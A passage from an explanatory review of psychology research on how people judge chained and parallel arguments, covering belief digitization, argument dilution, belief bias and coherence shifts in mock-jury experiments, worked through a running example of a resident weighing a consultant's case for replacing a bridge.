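If the resident gives each of the consultant's five steps 80% and averages, she will answer 80% for the whole chain, though the right answer for independent steps is 33%. She would also answer 80% for a chain of fifty such steps. If she digitizes, she will treat the sensors as accurate when she considers the trend, the trend as real when she considers the forecast, and so on. By the fifth step, she has only that step's 20% doubt left. If she then treats the fifth step as true too, she will be almost certain of the whole argument, even though she still gives each step 80%.

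The same thing could happen if the resident doubted only one claim. Without the inspector's report, her 60% confidence in the forecast should leave her 58% sure that the town must replace the bridge. If she treats the forecast as true, she will be 90% sure.

Digitization could also make her too sceptical. Suppose she reads a parallel argument with three independent reasons for building a new bridge. Each reason has a 40% chance of being true and would be enough on its own to justify the bridge. The chance that at least one is true is 78%, but if she treats each reason as false because it is more likely false than true, she will see no case for the bridge.

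Johnson argues that people may have to reason like this because the alternatives multiply quickly. Five steps that can each be true or false give 32 combinations, and nobody reading a consultant's paper will consider them all. Following one plausible sequence of events is much easier. The consultant's paper already provides one, in which every step is true, and the resident would have to work out the others herself.

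However, no one in these experiments had to follow five steps. The tasks were a few sentences long, and most were about artificial situations that participants had no reason to care about. A resident whose taxes will pay for the bridge might think harder about what happens if the forecast is wrong. Nobody was trying to persuade the participants, either. A persuader could make the problem worse by presenting each step as settled before going on to the next, or reduce it by giving readers a motive to look for mistakes.

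### Changing someone's mind about one claim

Around 1960, the social psychologist William McGuire asked students how likely they thought many statements were to be true. Some of these were the premises and conclusions of syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises together imply a conclusion. The students later read messages that argued for a premise but did not mention the conclusion. Their belief in the premise rose, and so did their belief in the conclusion, but by less than logic required.

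If a climate scientist's talk raises the resident's belief in the forecast from 60% to 80%, her belief in the conclusion should rise from 58% to 74%. McGuire's results suggest that it would rise by less. So people may adjust their belief in a conclusion too little when they become more confident in a step, just as they adjust it too little when they doubt one. This gives the resident some protection against a misleading argument for the forecast, because her view of the bridge will change less than her new belief in the forecast warrants. But it also weakens the effect of a good argument against the forecast.

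A small change in belief in the conclusion can be correct. In his experiment with nine invented situations, Wyer used a formula that also counts the chance that a conclusion is true when the premise is false. If the resident has read the state inspector's report and would be 85% sure of the conclusion even if the forecast were wrong, the scientist's talk should raise her belief only from 88% to 89%.

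Digitization would explain some of McGuire's shortfall. A reader who treats the forecast as true when she is 60% sure of it has no reason to change her belief in the conclusion when she becomes 80% sure. That belief would jump only if the talk raised her confidence in the forecast from below 50% to above 50%. Johnson and Hill describe investors this way: news that lowers the chance of some event from 70% to 30% could affect them as much as news that something certain had become impossible. A small rise in average belief in a conclusion may mean that a few people changed their minds completely or that everyone changed slightly, and researchers can tell which only by looking at individual answers.

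## Experiments in which people rate flawed arguments

Most readers form a general impression of how good an argument is, and few put a probability on each step. Psychologists study that impression by asking people to rate the quality of written arguments with known flaws. Readers notice many of the flaws, but their ratings also depend on things like the argument's length and whether they already agree with it.

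### Careful reading and shortcuts

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that a message can persuade people by two routes. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes one route as thinking carefully about the arguments and the other as relying on "peripheral cues", such as who is speaking. A resident who drives over the bridge every day might work through the consultant's five steps, while someone who never uses it might notice only that an engineer has written a long report.

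The theory predicts that the quality of the arguments will matter most to people with something at stake. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested this in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement that gave strong or weak arguments for a product. Either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed the product. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who weren't.

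The number of arguments in a message can also persuade people. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites a finding by Petty and Cacioppo that people who seemed to be relying on shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Readers often have to examine a message closely to see that its arguments are weak, so someone who judges it by length is likely to miss their weakness.

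Numbered steps and words like "therefore" might work the same way. They often accompany careful reasoning and are easy to see, while checking the forecast in step 3 takes effort. But these experiments don't test this idea, because they varied the endorser and the number of arguments, not how well organised the text looked.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a reason to expect such an effect. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a sign that they have thought about a question for long enough, and Nguyen argues that they often rely on a feeling of clarity. A speaker who can produce that feeling without real understanding can therefore get people to stop thinking too early. On this view, the resident might stop asking about the forecast because the paper makes everything seem to fit, even though she has learned nothing more about corrosion.

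The two-route experiments are also hard to apply to doubt because a "strong" argument can mean two things. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken point out that an argument for a policy may be strong because the promised effects are desirable or because they are probable. Petty and Cacioppo did not separate the two. A careful reader may prefer "the new bridge will save lives" to "the new bridge will look smart" without considering how likely either is. So even readers who respond to strong arguments may not have considered whether the claims are true.

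### Spelling out the reasons

A writer who sets out every step gives readers more to object to. O'Keefe, in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, discusses whether this should make a message less persuasive. Full detail also leaves readers with less to work out for themselves, and they may find an argument more convincing when they have supplied part of it. But the details may be good evidence, and readers may assume, without checking, that someone who names sources and gives exact figures is honest and well informed.

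Stating the conclusion openly seems to make a message slightly more persuasive. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) reports O'Keefe's review of 17 studies, in which messages that stated their overall conclusion persuaded people more than similar messages that left it out. The correlation was about 0.10, so stating the conclusion accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how far people were persuaded. Setting out five steps exposes a writer to more criticism than stating a conclusion does, and its effect could be different.

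### Arguments that include evidence against themselves

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how much they believed eight political claims. They then rated the quality of a 75-word argument about each claim. Good arguments gave evidence that consistently supported the conclusion. Inconsistent arguments began and ended with evidence for the conclusion but had evidence against it in the middle. One argument for keeping abortion legal, for example, included the objection that abortion encourages people to see human lives as disposable. A third group relied mainly on the endorsement of an authority, such as President Biden.

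Participants rated the good arguments highest and the appeals to authority lowest. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, repeated the experiment with 112 Americans but left out the appeals to authority. Both experiments used a six-point scale for quality:

| Difference in average quality rating | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
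|---|---|---|
| Good arguments over inconsistent ones | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Inconsistent arguments over appeals to authority | 0.66 | Not tested |
| Strongest believers in the conclusion over strongest disbelievers | 1.95 | 1.2 |

Deans-Browne and colleagues suspect that participants overlooked the inconsistencies because the evidence around them was strong. But participants could also have noticed the contrary evidence and still preferred the inconsistent arguments. Each gave separate reasons for its conclusion, and the objection in the middle could be true without making those reasons false. An argument with two good reasons and one good objection may well be better than a politician's opinion. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because participants did not say whether they had noticed the objection.

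The 2025 experiment included a surprise memory test. Participants saw statements one at a time and rated how sure they were that each had appeared in an argument they had read. They could tell old statements from new ones, but somewhat less well for the inconsistent arguments. They may have formed a less clear idea of those arguments, or the test may have been harder because a statement on either side could plausibly have come from an inconsistent argument.

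### Agreeing with the conclusion

The last row of the table shows belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument more highly if they already believe its conclusion. In both experiments, this bias was larger than the effect of the flaws. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe a similar earlier experiment in which it was about 2.5 times as large as the difference between good and bad arguments.

These comparisons are between the most extreme believers and the most extreme disbelievers. They also depend on the materials, since worse arguments would have made the effect of quality larger. Belief raised the ratings of good and inconsistent arguments by about the same amount. If the resident is like these participants, wanting a new bridge will lead her to rate every argument for one more highly, but she will still tend to prefer the good arguments to the bad.

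Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, found something similar with one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. In their first experiment, people's beliefs did not predict how well they could tell sound arguments from unsound ones. This seems to conflict with *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019), which found that political beliefs impaired both liberals' and conservatives' judgements of whether syllogisms were valid. Both groups were worse at recognising valid arguments against their own side and invalid arguments for it.

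But the same bias could produce both results. Suppose a reader is too quick to call an argument valid when she likes its conclusion, and too slow when she doesn't. She will accept some bad arguments for her side and reject some good ones against it, as Gampa and colleagues found. She may still be as good as anyone at telling better arguments from worse ones when she likes all their conclusions.

Prior belief can be a sensible guide. If the resident has seen strong evidence that the bridge is unsafe, a consultant who says so has earned some trust. However, the 2025 experiment asked participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge whether the conclusion is true instead, because rating the support is too hard. A reader who does this could overlook a weak step in an argument for something she already believes.

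### Longer arguments

Psychologists have also tested the effect of length with arguments that generalise from some categories to others. For example, someone might argue that horses and mice have a certain enzyme, so rabbits have it too, and could lengthen the argument by adding more animals. In three experiments, people judged logically invalid arguments to be stronger when they were longer, but valid arguments to be weaker. This pattern remained when people were warned not to use length as a cue, and it was the same for reliable and unreliable speakers.

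People's ratings of the invalid arguments may have been reasonable. If five kinds of animal have the enzyme, that is better evidence that rabbits have it than if only one does, though it is still not proof. A warning about length may have had little effect because people were responding to the extra evidence. Their ratings of the valid arguments are harder to defend, since adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. Longer arguments therefore do not always seem better, and researchers have since had to ask whether longer AI explanations seem better.

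### What readers remember and object to

Readers may forget an argument's exact claim within moments of reading it. In another three experiments, people read short arguments, such as one that the United States is right to intervene abroad because local events can affect the whole world. They remembered the theme better than the precise claim, such as whether the country "should intervene" or "is right to intervene". They had less trouble remembering similar statements from stories. Skilled readers did better overall but had the same problem.

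This matters because people who recalled the claims more accurately were also better at recognising badly formed arguments, even when the researchers allowed for reading skill. The resident may remember that the paper was about accelerating corrosion but forget whether the consultant said it *will* continue or *could* continue. Past sensor readings might support the claim that it could continue but not the claim that it will.

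In *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning*, people who objected to the editorials tended to question whether the claims were true more often than whether they supported the conclusion. The resident fits this pattern, since she doubted two of the steps but never thought of closing the bridge.

### When weak reasons lower belief

In other experiments, people did distinguish weaker arguments from better ones. In *Argument-stretching*, Vössing (2023) tested whether voters react to political arguments that are slightly weak but not obviously false. In three experiments in Germany, with 332, 1,306 and 348 participants, people read a news article about a politician who had voted for a new European tax. The politician justified the vote by saying that the tax would advance a goal such as European identity or free markets. In the first experiment, participants rated the validity of the weaker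 justifications at 50 out of 100 on average, and the better ones at 65.

Participants who read a weaker justification also supported the politician less, by 10.5, 6.1 and 7.7 points out of 100 in the three experiments. Their support for the tax itself was 5.7 points lower in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second. So people can respond less favorably to a weak argument even when no one points out what is wrong with it. But the weaker and better justifications appealed to different goals, and some participants may simply have disliked free markets. The politician also gave only one justification, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a weak reason appears among stronger ones.

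In what researchers call the dilution effect, weak information reduces the impact of strong information. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, studied it in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe. They also remembered more of the major side effects than the other group did, so they had not paid less attention.

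The average effect was modest, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Sivanathan and Kakkar attribute it to averaging, in which people give a headache and a stroke each some weight and arrive at a judgment in between. When they printed the major side effects in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, the effect disappeared, presumably because readers gave the major ones more weight.

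Participants may have averaged the side effects only because they were asked how severe these were overall. An average is a reasonable answer to that question, and adding dry mouth to the list does lower it. Sivanathan and Kakkar partly addressed this objection in another experiment by also asking how safe it would be to take the drug. The full list still made the drug seem less dangerous, although an extra side effect can hardly make a drug safer.

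People may treat reasons for a conclusion the way they treat side effects. In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2023) quotes Ronny Fernandez's claim that people judge a position by the average quality of the arguments for it. Kokotajlo had noticed that when he explained why he expected advanced AI soon, he often seemed less persuasive if he gave more than his two best reasons. Listeners would focus on a dubious one and then reject the whole set.

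A commenter suggested that the listeners might have accepted the good reasons without saying so, because people tend to comment on whatever sounds wrong. The commenter also proposed that people add up reasons but stop listening once the case starts to sound implausible. If so, a weak reason should do more harm at the beginning than at the end. Sivanathan and Kakkar found no clear difference between putting the minor side effects before the major ones and putting them after, though people may listen to a list of side effects differently from an argument.

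An article from the Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which people imagined being jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the more guilty they thought the defendant was, and more defence arguments had the opposite effect. If people only averaged the arguments, seven of equal quality should have had the same effect as one, so simple averaging can't be the whole explanation either.

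Averaging can explain this result if people include their starting opinion in the average. Suppose a juror begins at 50 on a scale of guilt from 0 to 100, and each prosecution argument on its own points to 90. One argument gives an average of 70, four give 82, and seven give 85. If the prosecution makes four of these arguments and then adds a weak one that points to only 60, the average falls from 82 to 78. The weak argument still suggests guilt, so it ought to raise the juror's belief slightly, unless it damages the prosecution's credibility or overlaps with the others.

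### Averaging in a series argument

Averaging makes a reader lower her rating too much for a weak reason in a parallel argument, but too little for a weak step in a series argument. Suppose the resident is 95% sure of four of the consultant's steps but only 40% sure of the forecast. Her doubt about the forecast lowers the average only to 84%, though the chance that all five steps are true is at most 40%. Adding a sixth step that she is 95% sure of would raise the average, even though another necessary step can only make the argument less likely to hold.

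A flaw can therefore lower an argument's rating and still leave readers much too confident. Participants took 0.79 points off an inconsistent argument, which shows that the flaw mattered to them, but there is no correct deduction to compare this with. Ratings of quality may also be a poor guide to persuasion. In an experiment with 231 British and 237 American participants, better arguments made the British more likely to accept the claims but had no such effect on the Americans.

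Layout could also affect the average. Large red type made people give more weight to serious side effects, so a consultant might get readers to give more weight to the sensor data by putting it in a bold chart and the forecast in a footnote. Readers seem most likely to average the items when they can take in each one separately, as in a short list. They seem more likely to rely on length or a tidy appearance when they have little at stake and don't examine the steps.

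None of these experiments tested a series argument with one weak step. Researchers could test one by giving people the consultant's paper with either a strong or a weak forecast, and with its steps either numbered or written as ordinary paragraphs. They would then ask how likely each step and the conclusion are. If readers average the strength of the steps, the weak forecast should lower their belief in the conclusion only a little in both layouts. If a tidy structure distracts them from the flaw, the weak forecast should lower that belief less in the numbered version, especially among people who never use the bridge.

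## How reaching a verdict changes belief in each argument

Averaging an argument's steps requires a settled opinion of each one, but in experiments on legal decisions, people's opinions of the arguments changed as they made up their minds about a case. They came to think better of the arguments for the side they were choosing and worse of those against it, which psychologists call a coherence shift. The resident's doubt about the forecast could fade in the same way, even if she learned nothing new about corrosion.

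### A libel case with six disputed points

The case that Holyoak and Simon gave their students was about Quest, an invented software company in financial trouble. An investor called Jack Smith posted a negative message about Quest on an online bulletin board. The share price collapsed, Quest went bankrupt, and it sued Smith for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points:

| Point | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
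|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was well founded |
| Cause | The message ruined the company | Bad management ruined it |
| Motive | Smith wanted revenge | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Company rule | Smith broke a rule about warning managers first | He followed it |
| Free speech | Society should regulate speech on the Internet | Society benefits from free speech there |
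| Comparison | The Internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers | It is like a telephone system, which libel law does not cover |

In the first experiment, 54 students rated these points on a scale from -5 to 5, once in unrelated settings before they had heard of Quest and again after giving a verdict. Thirty of them also rated the points between those two times. Six of the thirty later changed sides, and Holyoak and Simon analysed them separately.

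The other 48 students split almost evenly, with 26 deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith. Yet 75% of them rated their confidence in the top two of five levels, and only 5% in the bottom two.

Before reading the case, the students who would later side with Quest rated its position at 0.37 on average, and those who would side with Smith rated it at -0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and -1.56. Ratings on all six points had moved towards each group's verdict.

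Averages like these could hide students who each found a single argument decisive, so Holyoak and Simon also looked at how the ratings were correlated. Of the 21 possible pairs among the six points and the verdict, only two had a significant positive correlation before the case, but 20 did afterwards. For example, a student who thought Smith wanted revenge now also tended to think the Internet was like a newspaper. At first, most students mildly agreed with both comparisons, but by the end those who accepted one usually rejected the other.

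People's early answers to only one question predicted their verdicts. Those who later sided with Quest agreed that the law should regulate communication on the Internet (1.96 on average), while those who later sided with Smith leaned against it (-1.09). Holyoak and Simon suggest that this difference may have led to the later ones.

These students revised their doubts about Quest's arguments before deciding for Quest, so they had much less doubt to overrule. This differs from belief digitization, in which the reader's stated confidence in the forecast stays at 60%, whereas a reader whose view has shifted sincerely reports a higher figure.

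Three students may have been exceptions. They first leaned towards Quest and then decided for Smith, but their final ratings still favoured Quest by 2.06 on average. They seem to have set their own ratings aside, though three people are too few to say much.

### When the change happens

The students who gave ratings in the middle of the experiment had a reason not to decide yet, because Holyoak and Simon had told them that another judge would soon rule on a related case. Holyoak and Simon asked them only which way they were leaning, but nearly all of the shift had already happened by then. The ratings hardly changed between the leaning and the verdict, although average confidence rose from 3.36 to 3.91 out of 5.

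Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed a rival account in which people weigh the alternatives impartially until they commit to one, and only then adjust their beliefs to fit the choice. If beliefs shift before people commit, the shift may help produce the decision.

But stating a leaning could itself be a small commitment, so Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) had half of a group of 50 students rate the arguments before stating any leaning (*The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*). That half's ratings shifted just as much.

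The researchers then stopped mentioning a decision at all. They asked 125 students to memorise the case. In a further experiment with 166 students, some prepared to judge the case, some expected to hear more about it later, and some prepared to explain it to another student. Only after the second set of ratings did the researchers ask everyone for a verdict. The table gives the gap in average ratings between students who ended up on opposite sides:

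| Task while reading | Gap before reading | Gap after reading | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to judge, but wait | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise the case | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Prepare to judge, to hear more or to explain | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

The three tasks in the last row produced shifts of about the same size. Another 25 students rated the points twice without reading the case, and their ratings did not become more coherent, so repeating the questions did not cause the shifts. A resident who reads about the bridge only to explain the dispute to a neighbour might therefore start to take sides and interpret the evidence to fit the side she favours.

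### Misremembering the earlier doubt

Holyoak and Simon's second experiment suggests that people may not notice that their opinion has changed, which would keep them from asking themselves why. Nineteen students rated the points, decided the case a week later, and after another week tried to write down their original ratings. They were told not to give their current opinion.

Smith's supporters had originally rated Quest's position at -0.30 on average but remembered rating it -1.32. Quest's supporters remembered their ratings almost exactly. With so few students, the difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so this result is only suggestive.

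A third experiment, with a delay of about half an hour, gave clearer evidence. Both groups remembered their first ratings as closer to their verdict than they had been, and a student's rating after the verdict was the best single predictor of the rating the student remembered. According to Simon and Read, a later study found the same error even when researchers paid people for accurate recall. If the resident's doubt about the forecast fades, she may believe she never had it.

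### How a network of claims settles

In 1968, the psychologist Milton Rosenberg compared a person's attitudes to metal disks on a floor, joined by green strings where they support each other and red strings where they conflict. Lifting one disk pulls up others. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, quote his description as an early sketch of what researchers now call constraint satisfaction. In such a model, each link favors agreement or disagreement between two claims without strictly requiring it, and a computer looks for the set of beliefs that best fits all the links together.

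The philosopher Paul Thagard built such a model, called ECHO, to show how people choose between competing explanations. Holyoak and Simon used a variant of it. Each claim has an activation between -1, for complete rejection, and 1, for complete acceptance. Links have positive weights between claims that support each other and negative weights between claims that conflict, and they work in both directions. An extra unit, fixed at 1, represents what the person already knows. The computer then repeats three steps:

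1. For each claim, multiply the activation of every neighbour by the weight of the link to it, and add up the results. This is the claim's input.
2. Let 5% of the claim's old activation fade, then push it towards 1 if the input is positive or towards -1 if it is negative.
3. Update every claim in this way, and start again until the numbers stop changing.

The second step uses a rule that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981 in a model of how people recognise words:

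If the input is positive: new activation = 0.95 × old activation + input × (1 − old activation)

If the input is negative: new activation = 0.95 × old activation + input × (old activation + 1)

Suppose the resident is considering three of the consultant's claims: the sensors are accurate, their readings show a trend, and the trend will continue. She is also considering two conclusions, to replace the bridge or to repaint it. What she already knows supports the first two claims (weight 0.05) and counts slightly against the third, the forecast (-0.02). Each claim supports replacement (0.1), and the two conclusions conflict strongly (-0.2). Before she thinks about the conclusions, the rule gives activations of 0.50 for each of the first two claims and -0.29 for the forecast. Activations are not probabilities, but the negative value means she leans against the forecast.

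In the first round, "replace" receives 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (-0.29), or 0.07. It started at zero, so its activation becomes 0.07. In the second round, the forecast receives -0.02 from her background knowledge and 0.1 × 0.07 from "replace". Its input is now a little less negative, and its activation rises to -0.28. Meanwhile, "replace" lowers the activation of "repaint" below zero. This raises the activation of "replace" in the next round, because a negative weight times a negative activation is positive. By the fifth round, the activation of "replace" is high enough to make the forecast's input positive.

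| Round | Sensors and trend (each) | Forecast | Replace | Repaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | -0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | -0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | -0.28 | 0.13 | -0.01 |
| 10 | 0.60 | -0.07 | 0.59 | -0.39 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.85 | -0.72 |
| Settled | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.88 | -0.78 |

The resident now accepts a forecast that she had doubted, although she has no new evidence about corrosion. The sensors and the trend made the conclusion more believable to her, which in turn made the forecast more believable. Her doubt made almost no difference to the result. If the forecast had started out as well supported as the other two claims, "replace" would still have settled at 0.88.

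Simon and Read calculate the coherence of a whole network by multiplying the two activations in each linked pair by the weight of their link, then adding up the results. In this example, the total rises from 0.06 to 0.38. Accepting the forecast lowers the total by 0.01 because the forecast conflicts with what the resident knows, but adds 0.05 because it agrees with the conclusion.

A firmer doubt survives the verdict. If the resident's background knowledge counts heavily against the forecast (-0.15), her belief in the forecast starts at -0.75 and rises only to -0.57, while "Replace" still settles at 0.83. She overrules the doubt without revising it, so the same model can produce either revised or overruled doubts. Simon and Read similarly expect firmly held beliefs to shift less than weak or ambivalent ones.

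The network in this example also has a serious flaw as a way to reason about a series argument: it adds up support as if the steps were separate reasons in a parallel argument. Two good claims can therefore make up for a bad one, even though the consultant's case fails if the forecast is false.

Holyoak and Simon used a larger network to simulate an imaginary student with only weak opinions about the libel case. The network settled on a firm decision for Smith and accepted all of Smith's arguments. This shows that constraint satisfaction can produce a coherence shift. It is weaker evidence that people think this way, because the researchers chose the links themselves and did not try to match the students' actual ratings.

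### The effect of one new fact

If claims influence one another through the conclusion, changing one should change the rest. In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon gave 64 students different accounts of Smith's past. Half read that he had a history of constructively criticizing companies he invested in, and half that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the second group, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% in the first.

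Smith's past is relevant to his motive, but it also affected people's views on the other points. Before the case, the two groups had similar views on truth, cause, free speech and the comparison with a newspaper. Afterwards, their average ratings of Quest's position were 0.93 and -0.71.

The students then decided a second case, about staff bonuses at another Internet company, which again depended on whether the Internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Smith's past had a small effect even on whether they credited this company's profits to its staff or its new computers, but it had no reliable effect on their verdict in this case.

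One of the four experiments in *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) used a murder case. Prosecutors accused an employee, Jason Wells, of killing a guard during a theft. When an eyewitness was "absolutely certain" of having seen Jason, 61% of participants found him guilty, compared with 35% when the witness was "not certain at all". The confident witness also affected how participants interpreted the rest of the evidence. On a scale from -5 to 5, their average agreement with the incriminating interpretations rose from -0.66 to 0.18, while their agreement with those that favoured Jason fell from 1.05 to 0.19. One interpretation in his favour was that he could not have reached his child's swimming event in time if he were guilty.

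In another of these experiments, participants judged whether a student called Debbie Miller had cheated in an exam. Some also read that a driver, probably drunk, had killed her brother four months earlier. Of this group, 30% decided that she had cheated, compared with 48% of those who read nothing about a brother. Those who read about his death also agreed more with interpretations of the evidence that favoured her.

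These percentages leave out 47 people who read about the brother. Of these, 43 said that a tragedy makes students more likely to cheat, and the other four did not consider his death a tragic event in Debbie's life. Including all 47 raises the 30% to about 36%, which makes the difference between the groups smaller. The effect on the incriminating interpretations is then no longer significant, but the other results hold.

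Simon, Stenstrom and Read also simulated Debbie's case with a constraint satisfaction network. Changes in the network correlated at 0.68 with changes in people's answers, and a similar simulation of another experiment reached 0.86. But each correlation is based on only eight measures. The researchers had also linked sympathy to innocence and anger to guilt in advance, so the network was likely to get the direction of most changes right.

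### Whether the shifts could be rational

It can be right to let a conclusion change one's opinion of the evidence. Without the inspector's report, the resident's 60% confidence in the forecast left her 58% sure of the conclusion that the town needed a new bridge. Of those 58 points, 54 came from the possibility that the forecast was right. If a perfectly reliable source then told her that the conclusion was true, without saying why, her belief in the forecast should rise from 60% to 93% (0.54 ÷ 0.58).

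But if the consultant's paper alone convinces her of the conclusion, she has no such source. Her 58% already takes the forecast into account, so raising her belief in the forecast because the conclusion now seems right would count the same evidence twice.

Some of the experiments provide independent evidence, as the diver's findings did for the sensors. An eyewitness who is certain is a reason to think Jason guilty, and if he is guilty and still reached the swimming event, the drive must have been quicker than his lawyers suggest. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) used a similar theft case. Simon and Read report that DNA evidence against the suspect made participants doubt both his alibi and his claim that florists usually deal in cash, which was part of his explanation for some money he had. It is sensible to doubt a probable thief's excuses, but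 without the probabilities needed to work out the right answer, we can't tell from ratings of agreement whether participants doubted them too much.

The first libel experiment has a different weakness. Some students may have found Quest's arguments more convincing when they read the case, and decided for Quest for that reason. The two groups' ratings would then diverge even if reaching a verdict had no effect on anyone's belief in the arguments. This explanation accounts less well for the correlations, since it gives no reason why a student who accepts one of Quest's arguments should also accept an unrelated one.

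Trust in Smith does not seem to be the reason. Someone who thinks he is dishonest should doubt what he says about the message as well as what he says about his motive, so his past should affect several points directly. Holyoak and Simon tested this with the data from their third experiment. Three statistical models with such direct effects did not fit the data well, but a model in which Smith's past affected the other points only through his motive and the verdict did.

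But the results for the individual points are less decisive. The two groups differed reliably on whether the message was true and whether it had ruined Quest, and Smith's honesty could be relevant to both. They did not differ reliably on free speech or on the comparison with a newspaper, where a change of mind would be hardest to defend. The argument that beliefs shifted irrationally therefore depends partly on the model's indirect links.

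The death of Debbie's brother provides a better test. It has no bearing on whether she hid a note in her sweater. A participant might reasonably want stronger proof before punishing a grieving student, which could justify fewer findings of guilt but not a different view of what the proctor and the other student saw.

Simon and Read describe a simpler example from an early study by Esch. Bob thinks Jim is stupid and boring, and then discovers that Jim wrote some poems Bob loves. When participants predicted what Bob would do, 46% said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think worse of the poems. Either change would make Bob's beliefs coherent. Thinking better of Jim is reasonable because good poems are evidence about their author, but Bob has already read the poems and liked them, so it is not reasonable for him to think worse of them.

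This distinction is central to the general theory Simon and Read proposed in 2023. They argue that the same process underlies many biases, including confirmation bias, in which people interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. Networks tend to settle around their strongest element, which may be good evidence but may also be an old opinion, a wish or an emotion. In their view, this is compatible with the idea that the brain approximates Bayesian reasoning, and simple networks of this kind often come close to the rational answer.

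The theory's breadth is also a weakness, because after the fact one can draw a network that settles on almost any answer, sensible or biased. To predict whether the resident will change her mind about the forecast or about the bridge, researchers would first have to measure the strength of her beliefs and the links between them.

### Balanced cases and student participants

Holyoak and Simon designed the libel case to be ambiguous, and few students in the 1990s probably had firm views on whether the Internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Weak opinions are the easiest to change, so people's beliefs would probably shift less on questions they know well than they did in these experiments. Simon, Pham and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply when the evidence clearly favours one side.

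However, the shifts also occur when people are not evenly split between verdicts. Simon, Snow and Read changed the strength of the evidence in one study and the standard of proof in another, which changed how many people reached each verdict but not the pattern of the shifts. They also found similar shifts among people with different attitudes. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match, which did not happen with the three students who switched to Smith.

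Leaving out people who change sides could also exaggerate the effect, though there were usually few of them. In the experiments by Simon, Pham and colleagues, they made up 4% to 6% of participants.

Beliefs also shift in people who are not students. *The Coherence Effect* tested adults aged 18 to 89 online, with average ages between 45 and 50. In the two experiments that measured beliefs before and after participants reached a conclusion, their views of the evidence moved towards that conclusion, much as the students' had. However, more than 80% had some education beyond high school, and none was deciding a real person's future. Simon and Read say that laboratories in several countries have found the effect, including in choices between job offers and in financial auditing tasks.

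Nearly all of these tasks presented two sides with competing evidence. The resident reads a single paper by one consultant, so she has no opposing arguments to discount. If the same process is at work, her belief in the doubtful steps should still rise as she comes to favor the conclusion, but a task like the libel case cannot show by how much.

In *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, Scharf, Forst and colleagues (2026) studied which beliefs are most likely to shift. Participants chose between holiday destinations using forecasts from several weather apps, and rated each app's accuracy before and after each choice. In the preliminary results, their rating of an app did not shift if its forecasts gave no reason to prefer either destination. A constraint satisfaction model predicts this, and it is hard to explain as random change in the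 ratings, which should affect every app.

The shifts were also larger for apps that people had trusted less at first. Some of this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually low rating tends to be followed by one closer to average. But if the pattern holds for arguments, the resident's opinion of the forecast would be more likely to change than her opinion of the sensors, because she trusts the forecast less. Scharf and colleagues asked some participants to choose intuitively and others to deliberate, and found no difference in how much the two groups' opinions shifted, so thinking harder may not protect her.

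## How a connected story survives weak witnesses and retractions

In the libel experiments, people's opinions of each argument shifted towards the verdict they were reaching. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie think the separate arguments matter less than this implies. In their story model, jurors build a causal story from the evidence and base their verdict on it, so doubt about one witness matters only if it damages the story.

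### How jurors reach a verdict

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide a juror's work into three stages. First, the juror builds a story of what happened. Witnesses testify out of order and leave gaps, so the juror fills in motives and missing events by drawing on knowledge of similar events and of what a complete story contains. Next, the judge tells the juror the possible verdicts and the requirements for each. Finally, the juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. In a murder trial, for example, the juror may have to decide whether being "pinned against a wall" counts as being "unable to escape".

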